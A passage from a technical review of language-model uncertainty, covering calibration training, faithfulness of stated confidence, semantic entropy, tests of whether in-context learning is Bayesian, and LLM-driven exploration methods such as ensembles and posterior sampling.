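| Correctness and Brier score | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
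| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then correctness and Brier score | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Starting with CalibSFT also improved both measures for four other reinforcement learning methods, on mathematics and elsewhere. This supports the view that the narrow range of starting values was limiting training. In Wang and colleagues' averages, the Brier reward raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.72 to 0.82 without CalibSFT. They therefore overstate the problem when they conclude from one training curve that this reward fails to help a model distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

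Training on correctness alone made the ECE worse outside the trained domain, as it did in Damani and colleagues' experiments. CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE there but lowered the AUROC, so the model expressed less confidence on unfamiliar subjects but its confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were correct. Even the best combination had twice the ECE on other subjects that it had on mathematics.

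### Calibration and faithfulness

Faithfulness is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its other signs of uncertainty, such as its token probabilities or the spread of its samples. A model can be calibrated without being faithful. If it is right on 70% of arithmetic questions and states 70% for all of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are unfaithful if its samples always agree on some questions and scatter on others. A model that gives the same wrong answer in 95 of 100 samples and states 95% is faithful to its samples but badly calibrated.

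Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Their training data allowed another shortcut, because every question of the same type had the same target confidence. A model could learn to state low confidence for all two-digit multiplication, even 10 × 10, which it may find easy. They argue that GPT-3 did more than this, since neither simple features, such as the size of the numbers, nor its token probabilities could explain its stated confidence. But because its stated confidence was not closely related to its token probabilities, it was not fully faithful to them.

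Guo and colleagues compared stated confidence with the share of correct answers among repeated samples for the same question. The correlation between the two rose from 0.18 to 0.52 with training. Among questions on which the model stated at least 70% confidence, the share of correct samples rose from 24% to 78%. This shows that stated confidence came to follow the difficulty of individual questions. It is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because when a model repeats one wrong answer, its samples agree perfectly but are all incorrect.

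Damani and colleagues checked whether the confidence levels a model states are consistent with each other. If a question has only one correct answer, the model's confidence in competing answers should add up to no more than 100%. A model that states 80% when it answers 1648 and 70% when it answers 1659 is inconsistent, because the total is 150%. After training with the Brier score, the totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA. They exceeded 100% on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than after training on correctness alone.

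Diversity loss can make calibration conflict with faithfulness. Suppose fine-tuning has made a model give the same answer in every sample, and answers of that kind are right 70% of the time. A stated confidence of 70% would be calibrated, but 100% would be faithful to the samples. Rewarding calibration then trains the model to express uncertainty that no longer appears in its samples.

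## How stated confidence differs from a learner's uncertainty estimate

If a model's answers with a stated confidence of 70% are right 70% of the time, readers know how far to trust them. A learner deciding what to try next needs different information, which even perfectly calibrated confidence may not provide.

### What an estimate needs to guide exploration

Upper confidence bound algorithms and Thompson sampling direct their exploration with an uncertainty estimate that meets four requirements:

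- It belongs to a particular option. Being uncertain in general does not tell a learner which option to test.
- It concerns the option's average value, not its next result. A learner that sought out unpredictable results would keep tossing a fair coin forever.
- It shrinks as the learner tries the option. If it stayed the same, the learner would never finish testing.
- It affects the choice. The largest Gemma 2 model often worked out which arm had the highest upper confidence bound and then pulled a different one.

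Stated confidence is text, and it need not meet any of the requirements for a learner's uncertainty estimate. A model usually gives one number for its answer and none for the alternatives. That number describes the chance that the answer is correct. Ordinary training does not link it to the amount of evidence the model has seen. The model also often writes the number after choosing an answer, when it can no longer affect the choice.

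If directed exploration needs an estimate of this kind, and stated confidence can be well calibrated without being one, then good calibration does not make a model good at exploring. The model might still explore in other ways, such as epsilon-greedy, which needs no uncertainty estimate. A stated number could also meet the requirements if it came from a suitable source. Ulmer and colleagues point out that a model can express in words an estimate that a separate method has calculated.

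### Two coins with the same forecast

Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and a second coin has never been tossed. If every probability of heads was equally plausible at the start, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins. A calibrated model should therefore state 50% for each.

The posteriors for the two coins are very different. After h heads and t tails in n tosses, the standard deviation of the posterior for a coin's probability of heads is

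√[(h + 1)(t + 1) / ((n + 2)²(n + 3))]

This is about 0.016 for the first coin and 0.29 for the second. The first coin's probability of heads is almost certainly between 0.45 and 0.55, while the second coin's could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

The difference also appears when we split the entropy of the next toss into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part, using the standard Bayesian formula given by Liang and colleagues. The aleatoric part is the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew the coin's true probability of heads. The epistemic part is the information that the toss would give about that probability.

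| | 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | Never tossed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the next toss | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation of the posterior | 0.016 | 0.289 |
| Total entropy of the next toss (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Epistemic part | 0.0005 | 0.193 |
| Chance that the next two tosses are both heads | 25% | 33% |

Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to explore. Suppose each head earns a reward of 1. Both coins earn 0.5 per toss on average at first, so the learner loses nothing on average by trying the new one. If it tosses the new coin ten times and then keeps whichever coin looks better, its average reward afterwards is 0.61 per toss. Over the next 1,000 tosses, that is about 114 more heads than it would get by staying with the old coin, and the stated 50% gives no indication of this possible gain.

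*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the practical example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and has to decide whether to pay for the rest. Data from more patients would reduce epistemic uncertainty about how well the drug works on average, but not aleatoric uncertainty about whether a particular patient will recover. Recording something new about each patient, such as a genetic trait, might reduce the aleatoric uncertainty. The company cannot tell from a single probability of recovery which kind of data to buy.

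### Calibrated forecasts that cannot guide a choice

A forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing between options. Suppose a website has ten advertisements and shows each visitor one. Five of them are clicked by 80% of the visitors who see them, and the other five by 20%. If the site picks advertisements at random, half of all visitors click, so a forecaster who always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated. But a site that relied on this forecaster would have no reason to prefer any advertisement, so it would keep choosing at random and average 0.3 fewer clicks per visitor than if it showed one of the better five.

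The forecaster's calibration also depends on which advertisements the site shows. If the site found the good advertisements by other means and showed only those, the same 50% forecast would be 30 percentage points too low.

A better forecaster would state 80% for the good advertisements and 20% for the bad ones. Those forecasts are also calibrated, and they allow the site to choose well among advertisements whose click rates are already known, but they are not enough for exploration. Suppose the site's best advertisement has a click rate of 60% after thousands of showings, and a new one could have any click rate with equal probability. The correct forecast for the new one is 50%, so a site that follows the forecasts will never show it, although there is a 40% chance that it is better.

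A forecast can therefore fail by leaving out differences between options, which measures such as the AUROC detect. It can also fail by leaving out how much evidence each number rests on, which can't be detected by checking single predictions against single outcomes.

### Semantic entropy

Agreement among repeated answers might seem a more direct sign of what a model knows than the confidence it states. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this agreement to find confabulations, wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one.

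Their method samples ten answers to a question at a temperature of 1. A language model then checks which answers imply each other, given the question, and the method groups those together. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculates the entropy over groups instead of over wordings. A simpler version uses only the share of samples in each group, so it works even when a company hides the model's probabilities.

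Suppose ten answers about the date of a treaty all have different wording, but six mean 1648 and four mean 1659. Treating each wording as a different answer would give an entropy of 2.30 nats, the highest possible for ten samples. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67

or about two equally likely meanings.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, biology and mathematics questions. Across 30 combinations of model and task, it predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. They also checked 150 claims that GPT-4 made in biographies of little-known people. Semantic entropy identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

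Semantic entropy is still not the estimate that an exploring learner needs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If a model samples "heads" or "tails" according to its beliefs about the next toss, the semantic entropy is 0.69 both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin whose bias is unknown. The method also cannot detect an error that the model makes every time.

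### When lost diversity looks like knowledge

Semantic entropy falls when a model gains knowledge, but it also falls when fine-tuning makes the model give its leading answer more often. Suppose a calibrated model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7 on one kind of question and 0.9 on another, with the rest going to a single alternative. Fine-tuning then raises these probabilities to the fifth power and rescales them, as lowering the temperature to 0.2 would. The leading answers are still right 70% and 90% of the time.

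| Leading answer is right | Semantic entropy before | Semantic entropy after | Ten samples agree before | Ten samples agree after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 0.61 | 0.07 | 3% | 87% |
| 90% of the time | 0.33 | 0.0002 | 35% | More than 99.9% |

After this training, all ten samples usually agree even on the harder questions, which was rare before, although the model has learned nothing about which answers are correct.

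The entropies stay in the same order, so someone who had the exact probabilities could still tell which questions are harder. Someone with only ten samples would usually see complete agreement on both. Taking more samples would help. Sampling at a higher temperature might also help if the training had affected every question in the same way.

Farquhar and colleagues' main tests used chat and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. An AUROC of 0.79 shows that the samples still differed in useful ways after fine-tuning. Because the tests did not include the base versions of these models, they cannot show how much information fine-tuning had removed. A direct comparison would calculate semantic entropy for a base model and its fine-tuned versions, using the same questions and prompt format. It would also have to account for changes in accuracy, because a model's samples should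 agree with each other more often when it has learned more answers.

Some of the lost information may survive inside the model. Liang and colleagues identify four stages at which researchers can observe uncertainty: the updates that parts of the network make, the resulting activations, the token probabilities and the meanings of the answers. Each stage follows from the one before, so a distinction lost at one stage cannot reappear later. This is consistent with their Qwen2.5 example, in which the activations indicated uncertainty that the answers did not. A method that reads activations might therefore depend less on output diversity, although such methods often need training on labelled examples.

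### Does a model update its beliefs like a Bayesian learner?

One objection is that a language model might keep something like a posterior without stating it. When a prompt contains a series of results, the model's predictions change to reflect them, which researchers call in-context learning. Falck and colleagues cite several papers, including one by Xie and colleagues, that describe this as approximate Bayesian inference. If those papers are right, the model's predictions contain the uncertainty estimate, even if its stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

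To test this idea, Falck and colleagues use a property of Bayesian learners called the martingale property. It says that a learner's predictions should not change, on average, when it adds results that it has made up itself. Suppose a coin has landed heads seven times in ten. With a uniform prior, the predicted chance of another head is 8/12, or 0.667. If the learner imagines a head next, its prediction for the following toss rises to 9/13, or 0.692. If it imagines a tail, the prediction falls to 8/13, or 0.615. It imagines a head two-thirds of the time, so the average is

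(2/3 × 0.692) + (1/3 × 0.615) = 0.667

which is the same as before. A model whose average prediction drifts has treated its own inventions as evidence. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

Six models were each given a record of coin tosses and continued it many times. When the record held 50 tosses and the models generated 25 more, most models' predictions stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, though GPT-4's often did not. Predictions fell outside that range more often when the models generated 100 tosses. The models did worse with numbers drawn from a bell curve. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly fell outside the expected range in the main test, and GPT-3.5 failed other versions of it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a simple medical task written in words.

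Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results rule out exact Bayesian updating in these models, but an approximation is often enough for a learner that explores. The results were also best on the short coin-tossing tests, which are the closest to a simple bandit problem. Small errors accumulate over long continuations. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step would make at least one error in 63% of 100-step continuations.

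A Bayesian learner's epistemic uncertainty should fall roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tosses, so four times as many tosses should halve it. It fell too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few tosses. The larger GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the expected rate.

Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin test. This would fit the wider pattern of fine-tuning making a model's probabilities less reliable. But the evidence for this explanation is weak, because the models differ in more than their fine-tuning and GPT-3.5 did best in the main bell-curve test.

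### Extracting the estimate from continuations

A program could use the same approach to tell the two coins apart, but it would need whole continuations because, as Falck and colleagues explain, single predictions are not enough. Suppose a Bayesian learner repeatedly simulates the next 100 tosses of each coin, and the program records the share of heads each time. For the coin with 1,000 tosses, the shares would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. For the untossed coin, it would be about 0.29, because some continuations would be nearly all heads and others nearly all tails.

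This estimate can meet the first three requirements, because it belongs to one coin, concerns that coin's average and should shrink with more tosses. A separate program could meet the fourth by using the estimate to choose. However, the continuations have to be long enough to reveal the average, and the tested models departed most from Bayesian behaviour on long continuations. The method also relies on the model's outputs being varied. If a model continued every record with an even mix of heads and tails, the estimate would show little uncertainty even for the untossed coin.

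Guiomar and colleagues found signs of a running estimate in a more recent model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In their game of finding the biased button, its activations tracked the round-by-round beliefs predicted by a model they had fitted to its behaviour. But language models do not always use their beliefs well when exploring. After 15 rounds with extended reasoning, the button GPT-5 named as its final answer had, on average, an 80% chance of being the biased one, while the button it pressed to gather evidence had only a 61% chance. The best strategy is to choose the most probable available button both times, though blocked buttons may explain part of the difference.

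### Training a model to report what it does not know

The usual calibration rewards would not train a model to state the right kind of uncertainty. If a model predicts one toss of each coin, it gets the best average Brier score by stating 50% for both. A model that represents the difference between the coins therefore scores no better than one that ignores it.

Scoring predictions about several tosses would reward a model for distinguishing the two coins. The chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the old coin and 33% for the new one. Over many new coins, a model that predicted 25% would have an average Brier score 0.007 worse than one that predicted 33%. This penalty is small, but longer series would separate the two cases more clearly. The chance of ten heads in a row is about 0.1% for the old coin and 9% for the new one.

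Training of this kind needs repeated results from the same option, whereas a typical question-answering dataset only marks one answer as right or wrong. Falck and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could bring models closer to ideal Bayesian behaviour, but they did not test this. A model trained to give better reports would still have to use them when choosing, unless another program made the choice.

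### Ensembles that choose which answers to compare

Researchers can also build the uncertainty estimate separately. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari et al., 2024) did this for preference data. Usually, the language model generates both responses in a comparison at random. The paper tested whether a learner could learn more from each comparison by choosing the pair deliberately.

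Google's Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate responses to each prompt in a broad set of requests for help, and an ensemble of ten small reward models scored them. The reward models started with different random weights, and a penalty for moving away from those weights helped keep the models different. They tend to agree about responses similar to those in the feedback and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

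Double Thompson sampling outperformed three alternatives: random pairs of responses, pairs that favour high scores from a single reward model, and pairs on which the ensemble disagrees most. It picks one reward model at random and selects the response that model scores highest, then repeats this until it finds a different response. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best.

Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that randomly chosen pairs reached after 30,000. Choosing the pairs with the most disagreement worked well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this method uses comparisons to reduce uncertainty about responses already known to be poor. An uncertainty estimate is therefore not enough, because the learner also has to account for whether a comparison's result could change its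 choice.

In the experiment, a single reward model and the ensemble predicted individual preferences about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting pairs of preferences jointly. As in the two-coin problem, scoring predictions one at a time did not show which learner had a useful estimate of its own uncertainty.

For one prompt, the simulated raters preferred one response 57.5% of the time. The ensemble's average estimate of this rate sometimes fell below 50%, but its margin of error still extended above 50%, and the estimate eventually recovered. The learner with a single reward model ended up preferring the worse response.

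A larger reward model based on Gemini Pro simulated the feedback for these results, so the saving with human raters could differ. The researchers used the reward models to pick the best of Gemini Nano's 100 responses, without fine-tuning Gemini Nano itself. If a less diverse language model had written 100 near-copies, the ensemble would have had little to choose between. An earlier proposal, *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023), instead represents uncertainty with an ensemble of language models and picks one at random to write both responses to each prompt.

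### Using temperature in place of a posterior

A simpler approach is to have a language model predict rewards and let a bandit algorithm choose the arm. In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two versions, mostly with GPT-3.5-Turbo. In one, the model reads the history and predicts a reward for each arm, and the algorithm pulls the arm with the highest prediction. The model's temperature starts high, so the predictions vary, and then falls on a fixed schedule.

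Sun and colleagues present this as Thompson sampling, with the model's random predictions in place of draws from a posterior. But the temperature falls for every arm at once, including arms the learner has never pulled. The method meets the third requirement only if the model's predictions happen to vary more for arms with less data. Otherwise it resembles epsilon-greedy with a shrinking ε.

The other version sets the temperature to zero and adds randomness through a formula. Each arm except the one with the best prediction gets a probability of

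1 / (μ + γ × gap)

where the gap is the difference between its predicted reward and the best one, and μ and γ are settings. The arm with the best prediction gets the remaining probability. If μ is 5 and γ is 50, an arm with a gap of 0.2 has a probability of 1/15, or about 7%, whether the learner has tried it once or a hundred times.

Both versions still performed better in simulated bandit problems than asking the model to choose an arm directly. In tasks based on real text, direct choice did about as well when the arms' descriptions helped to predict the rewards, but much worse when they did not. Useful exploration therefore does not require a full uncertainty estimate for every option, so the argument about stated confidence supports only limited conclusions.

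### A posterior written in words

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, used language models to carry out posterior sampling, an extension of Thompson sampling to multi-step problems. One model keeps a written summary of what the learner knows and how uncertain it is. Another reads the summary and writes one plausible description of the world. A third acts as if that description were true. After each attempt, the first model updates the summary.

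Like a stated confidence, the summary is text, but the procedure makes it meet the four requirements. In a bandit problem, the researchers described a uniform prior for each arm in words, and GPT-4o then kept count of each arm's successes and failures. Such a record would distinguish the two coins because one entry would list 500 heads and 500 tails, and the other would be empty.

The weak step was drawing a plausible world from the summary. Arumugam and Griffiths used the same five-armed problem as Krishnamurthy and colleagues. Even at a temperature of 1, GPT-4o's draws often favoured the arm with the most successes so far, which made the learner nearly greedy. Raising the temperature to 1.2 brought the learner's behaviour closer to real Thompson sampling. Its regret over 100 rounds was then lower than the standard algorithm's, though this is from only 20 runs.

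Diversity loss could cause this kind of failure. A correct draw for the untossed coin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If a model writes 0.5 every time, its draws make the coin look the same as one tossed 1,000 times, even if its summary is accurate. Jang and colleagues found a similar gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it in other instruction-tuned models. In a simple bandit problem, a random number generator could make the draws from the recorded counts, but this is harder when the possible worlds are described in words.

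Such tasks are the main reason to use language models for posterior sampling. In a customer service task, the learner had to find the cause of a customer's problem within 20 questions or suggestions. GPT-4o first listed possible causes and their probabilities, but sometimes left out the real cause. When the researchers made sure the list included it, the learner did far better than the other language model agents they tested. With the original list, none of those agents did significantly better than the learner. Posterior sampling cannot find a solution that its prior rules out, and a model with less varied ideas would probably leave out the correct solution more often.

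The method also did better than the other agents at guessing three-digit combinations and five-letter words, without any instruction to explore. In the word game, replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved every agent, but the best of the other agents with DeepSeek-R1 was still not significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o. Feedback in these games is certain, so one guess can rule out many possibilities, and the learner does not have to estimate averages from noisy results.

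A problem with random outcomes was harder. In a shortened version of RiverSwim, a standard test of exploration, the learner can collect a tiny reward by drifting downstream or try to swim upstream for a reward 200 times as large. Each attempt to swim upstream has a 35% chance of success. GPT-4o could not keep its summary of this environment accurate. With the reasoning model o1-mini, the method did about as well as ordinary posterior sampling, while an agent that learned directly from its history settled for the small reward in 60% of its runs. In a longer river, the model again had trouble planning, even though the method still gave it the possibilities to consider.
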